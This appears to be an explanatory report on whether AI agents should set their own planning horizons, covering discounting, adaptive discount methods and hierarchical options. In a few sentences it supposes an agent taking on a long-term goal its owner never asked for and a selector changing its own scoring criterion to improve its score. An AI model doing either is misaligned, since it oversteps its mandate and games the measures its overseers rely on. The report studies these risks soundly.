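# Should an AI agent be allowed to choose its own planning horizon?

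## What a planning horizon is and who can set it

Researchers in artificial intelligence use "planning horizon" to mean either how far ahead an agent looks when it chooses an action or how far into the future it cares about the results. Designers often fix the horizon in advance, but many systems now adjust it themselves. Several safety arguments, however, rest on the assumption that the horizon is short and stays where the designers set it.

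An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. One example is a program that manages the stock of a small grocery. Each evening it checks what is on the shelves and orders more, and the order is its action. Its reward, the number that measures how well it is doing, is the day's profit. Its policy is the rule that determines what it orders based on what it observes, such as buying thirty cartons of milk when fewer than ten remain. An episode is a series of actions whose rewards are counted together, which in this case could be a quarter of the year. Training doesn't count what happens after an episode ends, so an agent that learns on separate quarters gains nothing in training by leaving the shelves full on the last night.

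The textbook chapter *Planning Horizon* sorts agents by how far ahead they plan. Some do not consider the future at all. A finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead, and one that looks only one step ahead is "greedy or myopic". An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead a finite number of steps that isn't fixed in advance. The stock agent would do this if it planned up to the next delivery without knowing when that would come. An infinite-horizon planner plans as though it will go on forever, so the stock agent would plan as though the shop will never close.

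### Discounting and the effective horizon

Planning without an end date raises a difficulty, because a sum of rewards that never stops may grow without limit. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, the usual remedy is a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ once more, and the agent tries to make the discounted sum as large as possible:

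G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). Counting the next 1/(1−γ) steps in full and ignoring everything after them gives the same total weight, so *POMRL* (2022), a paper on learning to plan from limited data, and many others treat 1/(1−γ) as the effective horizon. This horizon is 1 step when γ is 0, 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

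The figure is a rule of thumb, since at γ = 0.9 about 35% of the total weight still lies beyond the tenth step. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, defines the horizon more strictly as the shortest distance that leaves no more than a small chosen fraction ε of the weight beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that with a constant γ, this distance is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. To cover 99% of the weight, an agent needs a horizon of 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

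Suppose the stock agent can either spend €20 tonight on milk that will sell for €30 tomorrow or spend €100 tonight on a freezer that will add €5 to every later day's profit.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 30 days off | Discounted value of the milk | Discounted value of the freezer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 0 | −€20 | −€100 |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 0.04 | +€7 | −€55 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 0.74 | +€9.70 | +€395 |

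At γ = 0 the agent never restocks, because it would pay for the stock tonight and the sales come later. At 0.9 it restocks sensibly but declines to buy the freezer, and at 0.99 it buys both the stock and the freezer.

Lengthening an agent's planning horizon can change its choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which one branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. With discount factor γ, the branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is close to zero when γ is near 0, peaks at 12.5 when γ is one half, and falls back to zero as γ approaches 1. The agent takes that branch at middling values of γ and the other branch at both extremes. An agent's behavior at two values of γ is therefore not a safe guide to what it will do between them.

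Designers also often choose a γ below 1 for mathematical convenience rather than because they think later rewards matter less. With bounded rewards, it keeps the sum finite. The introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it also gives strong guarantees that standard planning methods will converge on an answer. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) offers another interpretation, in which 1−γ is the chance that the process stops at any given step, for example because a robot breaks down. Under that interpretation, a stock agent with γ = 0.99 weights every day equally and plans for a shop that will last 100 days on average.

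### Four meanings of "horizon"

Lookahead depth is how many steps an agent simulates or writes out before it acts. The computation required grows quickly with depth. With ten possible order sizes each evening, a five-day lookahead has 100,000 sequences to compare. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines a problem's "effective planning window" as the shortest lookahead that is enough to act optimally, and the paper's bound on the experience an agent needs grows exponentially with that window.

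For agents built on language models, lookahead depth is the length of the plan they write. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agents with the same goal, answering questions correctly. One kind wrote a complete plan of database queries or searches before making the first one, while the other planned one call at a time. The full planners used a third to half as much text, and they were about as accurate as long as they could replan after a failure.

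An agent's preference horizon is how far ahead outcomes still count in what the agent itself values. Saying that the stock agent values next month's profit means only that next month's profit can change what it orders tonight.

How far ahead an agent forecasts and how far ahead it values rewards can easily differ. Suppose the owner gives the agent a simulator that projects sales sixty days out, but sets γ to 0. The agent can correctly forecast that the shelves will be empty by Thursday, but it still orders nothing, because Thursday's sales carry no weight. Now suppose the owner removes the simulator and sets γ to 0.99. During training, the agent learns a Q-value for each combination of stock level and order, which is the discounted sum of rewards it can expect after placing that order. At closing time, it compares the Q-values for tonight's stock level and picks the order with the largest.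 It simulates nothing, but months of later profit still affect the choice because the Q-values already include them. Limiting how much an agent may plan therefore does not limit how far ahead it values rewards.

There can be good reason to plan over a shorter horizon than the one used to judge results. *POMRL* considers agents that must estimate how the world works from limited data, and it uses one discount factor, γ, for planning and a higher one for evaluation. When data are scarce, a long plan relies on an inaccurate model of the world, so planning with a lower γ can earn more reward even when the higher γ is used to measure it. The best γ for planning rises as the agent gathers data. An owner who cares about results over a whole year may therefore get better ones by letting a new stock agent plan only a week ahead.

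The optimization horizon is the number of steps of later reward that training uses to reinforce an action. The owner could score each order by that day's profit alone, or by everything the shop earns until the end of the quarter. For the simple agent with its table of Q-values, the optimization horizon is practically the same as the preference horizon. The link is looser for large neural networks, because training influences what the network ends up pursuing but doesn't specify it directly. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, warns against assuming that a system trained to maximize a reward will seek that reward in use, and notes that this assumption often fails when the new setting differs from the training one. A short optimization horizon is therefore some evidence of a short preference horizon, but it doesn't prove it.

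The horizon that appears most often in the news is a different kind of quantity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a task time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. According to Levine, the figure for software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster lately, rising from tasks that take a person seconds to tasks of about sixteen hours by May 2026. That month METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI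 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

These time horizons measure how difficult a task a model can complete, judged by how long it would take a person. They don't measure how far ahead the model plans. A model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would, and it gets the same score whether it followed a long written plan or reacted to one error message after another. The figure also varies with subject matter in a way that foresight would not. METR (2026) cautioned in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models saw the screen poorly. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

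Task length in hours is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% however the analysis changed, but that a systematic error in the human timings could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

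METR's figure is still indirectly relevant to planning. Its typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that can be understood only from the earlier work. A model that can do a day or more of such work could carry out a long plan if it had one. Whether it has any use for one depends on its preference horizon, which METR does not measure.

### Who makes the choice

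The task time horizon is a result that nobody sets directly. The other three can be set by the designer, by the learning process, or by the agent while it runs.

Traditionally, the designer chooses the horizon, which has always been a little awkward because the choice is partly arbitrary. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent, describes the horizon as the only significant arbitrary element in the model. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that any fixed horizon is too short for some task. The designer can instead use a formula that makes the horizon grow with the agent's age. If the reward on day k carries weight 1/k², an agent on day 100 gives day 141 half the weight of the current day, and on day 1,000 it gives that same half weight to day 1,414. The agent still doesn't choose its horizon, because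 the designer wrote the formula in advance.

A learning process can choose the horizon by trying different horizons, or slightly adjusting a parameter, and keeping whatever scores best. The part of the system that sets the horizon is the horizon selector, and the score used to train or judge it is the selection criterion. In *POMRL*, the best planning discount is the one with the smallest loss when measured using the higher evaluation discount, and the search never goes above the evaluation discount. The process chooses the planning discount, but people set the evaluation discount. If the process had been free to change both, it could have improved its score by changing what counted as a good result.

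An agent chooses its own planning horizon when it sets that horizon while working. A language-model agent routinely chooses its lookahead depth, each time it decides whether to plan the whole job or just try the next command. Its preference horizon is harder to identify because the model has no explicit γ that an engineer could read or lock. The agent might lengthen this horizon by adopting a standing goal, such as making a shop profitable by next summer, when the owner asked it only to handle tonight's order. An agent that does have an explicit γ and freely revises it over time will sometimes abandon its own earlier plans, a failure of time consistency. An agent cannot change its optimization horizon unless it can influence its own training.

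The places where a horizon can be set overlap. An agent that picks its horizon at run time learned how to pick through training, and a person chose the criterion for that training, perhaps considering only the success rate. An owner who lets a stock-ordering agent decide how many days of sales to simulate gives it control over some computing time, whereas letting it decide how many days of profit count gives it control over part of the definition of its job. The agent's orders may look the same for weeks in either case. The report's question therefore needs to be narrowed to which of these choices, over which kind of horizon, people can leave to the agent.

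## How learning agents adjust their own discount factor

The simplest agent that sets its own horizon is a reinforcement learner with an explicit discount factor, γ, because engineers can read its value and track how it changes. Letting γ change makes sense because the agent may do best with a short planning horizon while it has little data and a longer one once it has more.

### Why a shorter horizon can earn more

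*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) traces the advantage of a short horizon to overfitting, which means treating accidents in a small sample as rules. Suppose the stock agent has two weeks of records, and on both Tuesdays a coach party happened to stop and buy all the yoghurt. A model built from these records would predict a rush every Tuesday. An agent that plans a day ahead may waste one order because of this error, while an agent that plans a year ahead may buy a second fridge to hold the extra stock.

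In the analysis, γ is the planning discount and γₑ is the evaluation discount. The planning loss is how much real-world value, measured with γₑ, the agent gives up by following the policy that looks best in its estimated model at γ.

Jiang and colleagues then counted how many policies could be optimal when the rewards are known but the effects of actions are not. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The number never falls as γ rises, and when γ is close to 1 it is a large share of all possible policies. With ten states and two actions, it grows from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024. When there are more candidate policies, a bad one is more likely to look best by chance.

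Their bound on the planning loss has two parts. With probability at least 1−δ,

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √( ln(2·S·A·N/δ) / (2n) )

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is how many times the agent has sampled each action in each state.

The first part is the loss from shortsightedness, which would remain even with a perfect model. It equals R times the difference between the two effective horizons, so it is (100 − 10)R = 90R when γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, and zero when γ = γₑ. The second part is the loss from errors in the model. It grows at least as fast as the square of the effective horizon and shrinks only with the square root of n, so an agent that doubles its horizon needs at least sixteen times as much data to keep this part from growing. The sum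 of the two parts is often smallest at some γ between 0 and γₑ, and this best γ increases with the amount of data.

The bound is useful for showing how the loss depends on its variables, but its numerical values are too loose to be useful. With γₑ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100R. For a problem with ten states and two actions, planned at γ = 0.99 with 95% confidence, the second part of the bound drops below 100R only after about 270,000 samples of every action in every state.

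The same pattern appears in experiments with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of that size, set γₑ to 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data but on average stayed well below 0.99. *POMRL* found a similar rise across a series of 15 related tasks, with five samples per state and action in each. The best γ was below 0.5 after the early tasks and above 0.7 after the later ones.

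Lookahead depth behaves the same way. Jiang and colleagues tested a planner on a simulated task in which a robot collects rock samples. They gave the planner an accurate simulator but limited it to 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs per decision. A medium depth earned the most reward at each limit, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

Being unable to observe the full state can be another reason for a short horizon. In a finite problem, raising γ above a certain value, the Blackwell discount factor, no longer improves the policy and adds only the risk of error. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) starts from this fact and shows that an agent that cannot tell some states apart has less influence, from its own point of view, over what it will observe next, so planning ahead is worth less to it. If actions have no effect on what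 comes next, an agent loses nothing by using γ = 0.

To test this, they generated 10,000 random ten-state problems and merged the states into fewer and fewer distinguishable observations. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of observations shrank, and with a single observation γ = 0 was optimal. They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With clean sensors the longest horizon (γ = 0.98) did best, with moderate noise some shorter horizons beat it, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. The random problems favour short horizons in one respect, though, because those agents acted only on their latest observation and so could not benefit from gathering information for later use.

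### Horizons that grow on a schedule

If the best horizon lengthens with experience, a designer can program the agent to lengthen its horizon as it learns. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) designed a learner whose effective horizon is the fifth root of the number of steps it has taken, updated each time that number doubles. They proved that after a number of steps proportional to τ⁵, the agent collects nearly as much reward as any policy whose average reward becomes clear within about τ steps, apart from a loss due to the agent's simplified view of its surroundings.

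One example is a service station with a slow mode and a fast mode that costs $0.50 a step. Each customer pays $1, but how quickly new customers arrive depends on the longest wait among the last dozen. Fast service is therefore profitable only if the agent sustains it. Two simpler agents stayed with slow service, though one occasionally tried the fast mode. The agent with the growing horizon switched to fast service, and its earnings rose.

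The schedule lengthens the horizon very slowly. Reaching a horizon of 10 steps takes about 100,000 steps of experience, which is 274 years for a stock agent that orders once a day. Dong and colleagues say the rate may be "onerously slow" and suspect that a better design could improve on it. They also conjecture that in some environments, any agent would need a time on the order of τ³ to plan effectively over τ steps. The schedule also doesn't depend on how well the agent is doing. Two shops with the same number of trading days would get the same horizon, even if only one had steady customers.

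### Tuning γ against a reference

To adjust its discount factor based on results, an agent needs a way to score candidate values and choose among them. Jiang and colleagues tried a simple method, cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, used two to plan with each candidate γ, and used a model built from the third to evaluate the resulting policy at the evaluation discount factor, γₑ. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and kept the γ with the best average score. At every amount of data, this method performed close to the best fixed γ for that amount, which no single fixed γ did. They warn that a small held-out sample can make a shortsighted policy look better than it is.

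Cross-validation works on a batch of data that the agent already has. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, adjust γ continuously while the agent learns. The agent collects a stretch of experience and updates its network's parameters, θ, to earn more reward as discounted by the current γ. The algorithm keeps track of how the new parameters, θ′, would have differed had γ been slightly higher. It then takes the next stretch of experience and scores the updated agent on it with a fixed reference discount, γ′. Finally it moves γ a small step in whichever direction would have raised that score:

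change in γ ∝ (∂J/∂θ′) · (dθ′/dγ)

J is the score under γ′. The first factor is how much the score changes with the parameters, and the second is how much the parameters change with γ. If a slightly larger γ last week would have led the stock agent to place orders that earned more this week, measured using γ′, then γ increases.

When γ changes, the agent's estimates of future reward can suddenly be wrong, because it learned them under the old γ. Xu and colleagues deal with this by giving γ to the network as an input, so that it learns estimates suited to many values of γ.

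A chain of ten steps illustrates the method. The steps alternate between a reliable reward of 0.1 and a random reward that averages zero. With a separate γ for each state and a reference discount of 1, the algorithm learned a high γ after the reliable steps and a low one after the noisy steps, which cut the noise out of the estimates. The method set a record on 57 Atari video games, a standard test for reinforcement learners. The Atari agents adjusted a single γ for all states because varying it by state had brought no significant benefit in early trials.

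The designer chooses the reference discount, γ′. Xu and colleagues say that γ′ should ideally represent the agent's true objective, and that in practice this means picking a reasonable value.

### Choosing with a bandit

An agent can learn several policies with different values of γ and choose among them, instead of adjusting a single γ. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot et al., 2020) does this with a multi-armed bandit, a simple algorithm that learns by trial and error which option works best, like a gambler finding out which of several slot machines pays the most.

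Agent57 learns 32 policies with one network. Each has its own γ, from 0.99 to 0.9999, which gives effective horizons from 100 to 10,000 steps. Each also has its own weight on a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Policies that weight the bonus heavily get the shorter horizons, because the bonus arrives at almost every step while points in a game may be rare.

At the start of each game, the bandit picks one policy, and the agent follows it to the end. The bandit favours policies with high recent scores, gives some preference to those it has seldom tried, and sometimes picks at random. It uses only scores from a window of recent games, because a policy that did badly early in training may have improved since. These are undiscounted game scores and exclude any novelty bonus. Early in training, the bandit may still favour a shortsighted policy with a large novelty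 bonus if that policy scores points in the game.

The skiing game shows why the choice of horizon matters. The player gets no reward until the end of the run, when the game adds a five-second penalty for each missed gate. An agent with a short horizon cannot connect that penalty with a gate missed early on. Agent57 was the first reinforcement learner to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games, but its self-chosen horizon was only one of several changes. Badia and colleagues also changed how the network represents the two kinds of reward and doubled the stretch of past experience over which it learns, which helped with long delays too. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a later agent that learns much faster and keeps the same arrangement with 16 policies, again scored by game reward alone.

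### Learning over many horizons at once

A bandit picks one horizon for a whole game, but an agent can also keep estimates for several horizons and combine them at every step. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) trained Q-values for many discount factors γ on the same experience and combined them with weights fixed in advance. They wanted to reproduce hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+t) and describes human and animal choices better than a constant γ does. The method works because the average of γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1+t). Because the weights are fixed, the agent does not choose among its horizons.

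*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, which Samiei, Precup and Masset published in July 2026, makes the weights adjustable. The agent keeps ten tables of Q-values. Nine have effective horizons that double from 2 to 512 steps, and the tenth has no discounting. A small network called a gate assigns each table a weight based on the current state, and the agent acts on the weighted average. The gate learns by reducing a prediction error, which is the difference between the average for the current step and the sum of the reward that follows and the average for the next step. This error always uses γ = 1. When the average is too low, the gate shifts weight toward tables with higher estimates, and when it is too high, toward tables with lower ones.

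The experiments used three tasks in a simulated grid, each worth up to 40 points. Fixed horizons gave a baseline:

| Task | What the agent must do | Best fixed effective horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Collect 40 scattered items | 16 to 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | Reach one goal and avoid lava | 32 to 512 steps |
| Four rooms | Reach a 36-point jackpot before it disappears, then collect eight small rewards | About 128 steps |

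Samiei and colleagues then ran the adaptive agent through the three tasks in turn, with 4,000 episodes of each, and repeated this in ten runs. It scored between 36 and 40 points, comparable to the best fixed horizon for each task. In the four rooms, it got the jackpot in every run but often missed some of the small rewards. The gate's choices were less reliable than the agent's scores. The gate put most of its weight on horizons that worked well in the foraging task, and did so in eight of ten runs in goal reaching. In the four rooms, it settled on a good horizon in four runs and gave more weight to poor ones in five. The paper does not account for the tenth run.

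The researchers also helped the agent by resetting its exploration at each change of task and giving it a learning rate they had tuned for the new task, so it never had to detect the change by itself. The theoretical argument for the gate is weak. It assumes that the table with the best horizon also has the smallest undiscounted prediction error. But a table with γ = 1 that had finished learning would have no such error on average, whether or not it led to the best behavior. The gate can therefore favor a shorter horizon for good reason only while learning is incomplete.

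*Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, October 2026) replaces the trained gate with a fixed rule based on the agent's confidence. The agent keeps five sets of Q-values, with γ at 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. For each action, it takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest of the five estimates, then converts the midpoints into action probabilities. Confidence is close to 0 when the probabilities are nearly equal and close to 1 when one action is much more probable than the others. The five sets are placed at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the same scale, and the further a set is from the current confidence, the less weight it gets.

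An agent with no confidence gives 54% of the weight to γ = 0.70 and under 3% to γ = 0.99, and at full confidence the two figures swap. With these settings, the weighted average of γ stays between about 0.77 and 0.96. Each set of Q-values learns with its own γ, so the rule affects only which action the agent takes.

Albelaihi and Altahhan tested the method on eight standard problems against four established algorithms, each using the fixed γ that had worked best for it. Their agent did best on the two problems where rewards arrive late. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, it averaged 203.6 steps per episode over training, 6.0% fewer than the best established algorithm. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm, it needed 2.1% fewer. On each of the other six problems, at least one established algorithm did better, usually by a small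 margin.

In a version with neural networks and three values of γ, the agent had the best average on all three problems. It beat a standard learner with γ fixed at 0.99 by 6% to 9%, although only the Mountain Car difference was statistically significant. Its lead over a version of Fedus and colleagues' fixed mixture was significant on Mountain Car and Acrobot. A schedule that raised γ from 0.80 to 0.99 nearly matched the agent at balancing a pole but did far worse on Acrobot.

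The proposed explanation is that short horizons keep early learning stable and longer ones dominate as the agent becomes more confident. A further test on Mountain Car complicates this explanation. Albelaihi and Altahhan replaced the confidence measure with two others, one based on how much the five estimates varied and the other on how much they disagreed, and also tried equal weights.

| What sets the weights | Average steps per episode | Average γ, first 50 episodes | Average γ, last 50 episodes |
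|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 203.6 | 0.782 | 0.816 |
| Variance of the estimates | 205.3 | 0.795 | 0.784 |
| Disagreement between the estimates | 206.4 | 0.796 | 0.787 |
| Nothing (equal weights) | 216.5 | 0.872 | 0.872 |

All three adaptive rules clearly beat equal weights, but the horizon lengthened under one and shortened slightly under the other two. So a horizon that grows during training can't by itself explain the gain, and an engineer who saw only the agent's performance could not have told whether its horizon was lengthening or shortening.

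Another weakness of the confidence rule, which Albelaihi and Altahhan acknowledge, is that it depends on the scale of the rewards. If the shop's owner recorded profit in cents instead of euros, every gap between Q-values would be a hundred times larger. The agent's confidence in the best order would rise, and it would shift to longer horizons even though nothing about the shop had changed.

### What the horizon is judged by

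In all these methods, people decide what counts as a good horizon. When the agent or its training process adjusts γ in response to results, the criterion for selecting γ has its own fixed horizon: γₑ in cross-validation, γ′ in meta-gradients, the undiscounted game score in Agent57, and the γ = 1 prediction error in the July 2026 gate.

The criterion needs a fixed horizon because a selector that scored each γ by the sum of rewards discounted at that γ would learn nothing about the task. If the shop makes €1 a day whatever the agent does, the discounted sum is €10 at γ = 0.9 and €100 at γ = 0.99. The selector would always choose the longest horizon as long as rewards were positive. If the shop lost €1 a day, the selector would choose γ = 0, which counts only the first day's loss.

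A selector judged on long-run results uses a low γ only when that improves those results. It keeps γ low while data are scarce, but a higher γ scores better once longer plans produce better results. A safety argument that relies on a low γ therefore cannot assume the selector will keep it low. A designer can cap γ by limiting the choices, as Badia and colleagues did at 0.9999 and Albelaihi and Altahhan did at 0.99.

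Neither the scheduled horizon nor the confidence rule uses a score while the agent runs, but people judged the results when designing them. For example, Albelaihi and Altahhan compared settings for how sharply the weights respond to confidence and kept the one with the shortest episodes. Even if longer horizons bring better results, an agent that follows such a rule can't learn to prefer them, but its designers can choose them when they next revise the rule.

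The criterion can also extend beyond the end of the task. Xu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the reference discount could have a longer horizon than the original problem, perhaps spanning many episodes. The stock agent might then get no credit in ordinary training for anything after the end of the quarter, while the process that tunes its γ gives credit to settings that leave the shelves full for the next quarter.

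## How hierarchical agents set their own time scale

The agents described so far make one decision per time step, so a horizon of ten decisions spans ten steps. A hierarchical agent works on two or more levels. The upper level picks a subtask, the lower level carries it out, and the upper level decides again only when the subtask ends. If the agent also learns when to end a subtask, it controls how much time each upper-level decision covers.

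### Subtasks with a stopping rule

The usual formal description of a subtask is the "option", which comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, still uses it. An option has an initiation set, which lists the situations where the agent may start it; a policy for acting while it runs; and a termination condition, β, which gives the probability that it stops in each situation the agent reaches. In Sutton and colleagues' example of opening a door, the agent may start only where there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

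The stock agent might have an option for clearing surplus yoghurt. It could start the option when the fridge is overfull, cut the price a little each evening, and stop when the surplus is gone. The upper level makes only one decision, but the option could run for three days or three weeks. Upper-level decisions can therefore come at irregular intervals, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) points out. If β is the same in every state, an option lasts 1/β steps on average, which is 50 steps when β is 0.02.

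Longer options reduce the computation needed to look far ahead. Sutton and colleagues showed this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a planner calculated the value of every cell in repeated sweeps, working outward from the goal. Each sweep looked one more decision ahead. With single moves, that extended the accurate values by one cell, so most cells still had no value after two sweeps. With options that led to the hallways, two sweeps covered the whole grid.

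Options can't raise the best score an agent can achieve, because it can reproduce any behavior with single actions, but committing to options can lower that score. In another task from Sutton and colleagues, an agent crossed a map using options that each led to a landmark. It needed 600 steps when it had to finish every option, and 474 when it could drop one as soon as another looked better. The best route using single moves took 425 steps. Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting options in this way never makes the result worse, provided the agent's value estimates are correct.

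### Learning when to stop

People wrote the stopping rules in those examples. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes an agent that learns its own stopping rules, along with the policy for each option. The designer has to specify only the number of options.

After each step, the algorithm compares two estimates of future reward. Q(s, o) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it continues with option o in situation s, and V(s) is what it can expect if it chooses an option afresh. The difference is called the advantage:

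A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Training raises the stopping probability when the advantage is negative and lowers it when the advantage is positive. If continuing the yoghurt sale is worth €40 and choosing afresh is worth €45, the advantage is −€5, so the sale becomes more likely to stop the next time the shop is in that situation.

In the four rooms, the learned options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways were useful. When the researchers moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than two learners without options. It also beat an earlier deep reinforcement learner on three of four Atari games.

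However, the options tended to get shorter during training. If the upper level always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest of the Q-values, so the advantage is never positive. Training can then raise the stopping probability but never lower it. Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding 0.01 to the advantage, which makes it positive for any option close to the best.

### Charging for each decision

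Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, gave a reason for such a correction, which is that making a decision uses computing time. They charge the agent a deliberation cost, η, whenever an option stops. Longer options spread this cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average cost per step is

(1 − γκ) · η

At γ = 0.99, the penalty is η per step for an option that always stops after one step, and about 0.03η per step for one that lasts 50 steps on average (κ = 0.98).

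The charge replaces the advantage A with A + η in the stopping rule. With η at €10, the yoghurt sale from the earlier example has a corrected advantage of +€5, so training now makes the sale more likely to continue. Training favors stopping only when a new choice is better by more than €10.

Without a penalty for switching options, the stopping probability quickly rose to 100% on the Atari games, so every option lasted a single step. With the penalty, the agent in the maze game Amidar kept the same option for long stretches and switched mainly at intersections. The best penalty settings also raised scores, for example from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero, but the results were erratic, and one low penalty reduced the Hero score to zero.

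The designer sets a penalty for each decision, and the agent learns how long its decisions should last under that penalty. The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the rewards, as Albelaihi and Altahhan's confidence rule does. If the shop's owner measured rewards in cents instead of euros but left the penalty η unchanged, it would hardly matter and the options would get shorter again.

Harb and colleagues also allow a separate discount factor, λ, for the deliberation costs. It sets the "computational horizon", which is how far ahead the agent counts the cost of its future decisions. At λ = 0, the agent counts only the cost of stopping now, so it can look far ahead for reward while ignoring the computing time its plans will need later.

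### Subtask length in recent work

A fixed charge is hard to tune, so Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, have the agent learn a charge for each option in each situation. They train the charge to match the gap in value between the current option and the best alternative. When another option is at least as good, the target is zero and the agent can switch freely. They show that the agent cannot learn the charge by maximizing reward minus charges, because a charge of zero would then be best.

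They compared this method with others in the four rooms, including a charge that Leal and colleagues proposed in 2025, which falls as an option gets longer:

| Charge for stopping | Average option length (steps) | Average route to the goal (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 27 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.3 | 30 |
| Falls with option length | 27.3 | 69 |
| Learned from the value gap | 3.0 | 19 |

All four agents had the same task and the same γ of 0.99, but their average decision length varied by a factor of 18. The agent with the longest options also took the longest routes. In a harder task, steering a ball through a maze, the researchers moved the goal halfway through training. The agent with the learned charge reached the new goal in 52% of its first ten attempts, compared with 18% for the fixed charge and 15% for the charge that falls with length. Results varied widely between runs.

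An agent can also choose directly how long an option lasts. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained an agent whose upper level chooses a duration each time it picks a behavior. The duration can be any power of two from 1 to 128 steps, so ten decisions can cover from 10 to 1,280 steps. They tested the agent on NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people tens of thousands of turns to win, and it outperformed the agents they compared it with.

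Matthews and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy helped the agent explore. Long-range planning does not seem to explain the result, since changing the upper level's discount factor had little effect on the score, and the agent did better with that factor near 0.99 than a non-hierarchical agent did with a discount factor of 0.9995. The discount applies to single steps, so choosing longer options did not by itself give distant rewards more weight.

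A hierarchical agent also need not finish a subtask before choosing again. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, let the upper level regain control before a subtask ends. The agent can then train by completing whole subtasks, which helps it explore, but choose afresh at every step once it is in use. They prove that in a two-level hierarchy, switching to step-by-step choice never lowers the expected reward if the upper level had already learned the best policy for whole subtasks. In a small grid example, the agent needed 12 steps on average when it finished each subtask and 11 when it chose afresh at every step. Training the upper level for step-by-step choice reduced this to 8. With more than two levels, the guarantee can fail because lower subtasks may pursue different rewards from those above them.

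An owner could therefore require a fresh decision every evening, often without reducing profit. That would limit how long the agent commits itself, but not how far ahead it values rewards.

### Discounting per step and per decision

Whether longer options extend the agent's horizon depends on what the discount factor counts. In the standard theory, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also follows, γ applies to every primitive step, meaning every single action. The value of an option that lasts k steps and ends in situation s′ is the expected value of

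R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

If γ is 0.9 and the first option lasts 50 steps, everything after it gets 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the total weight. The effective horizon is still 10 steps.

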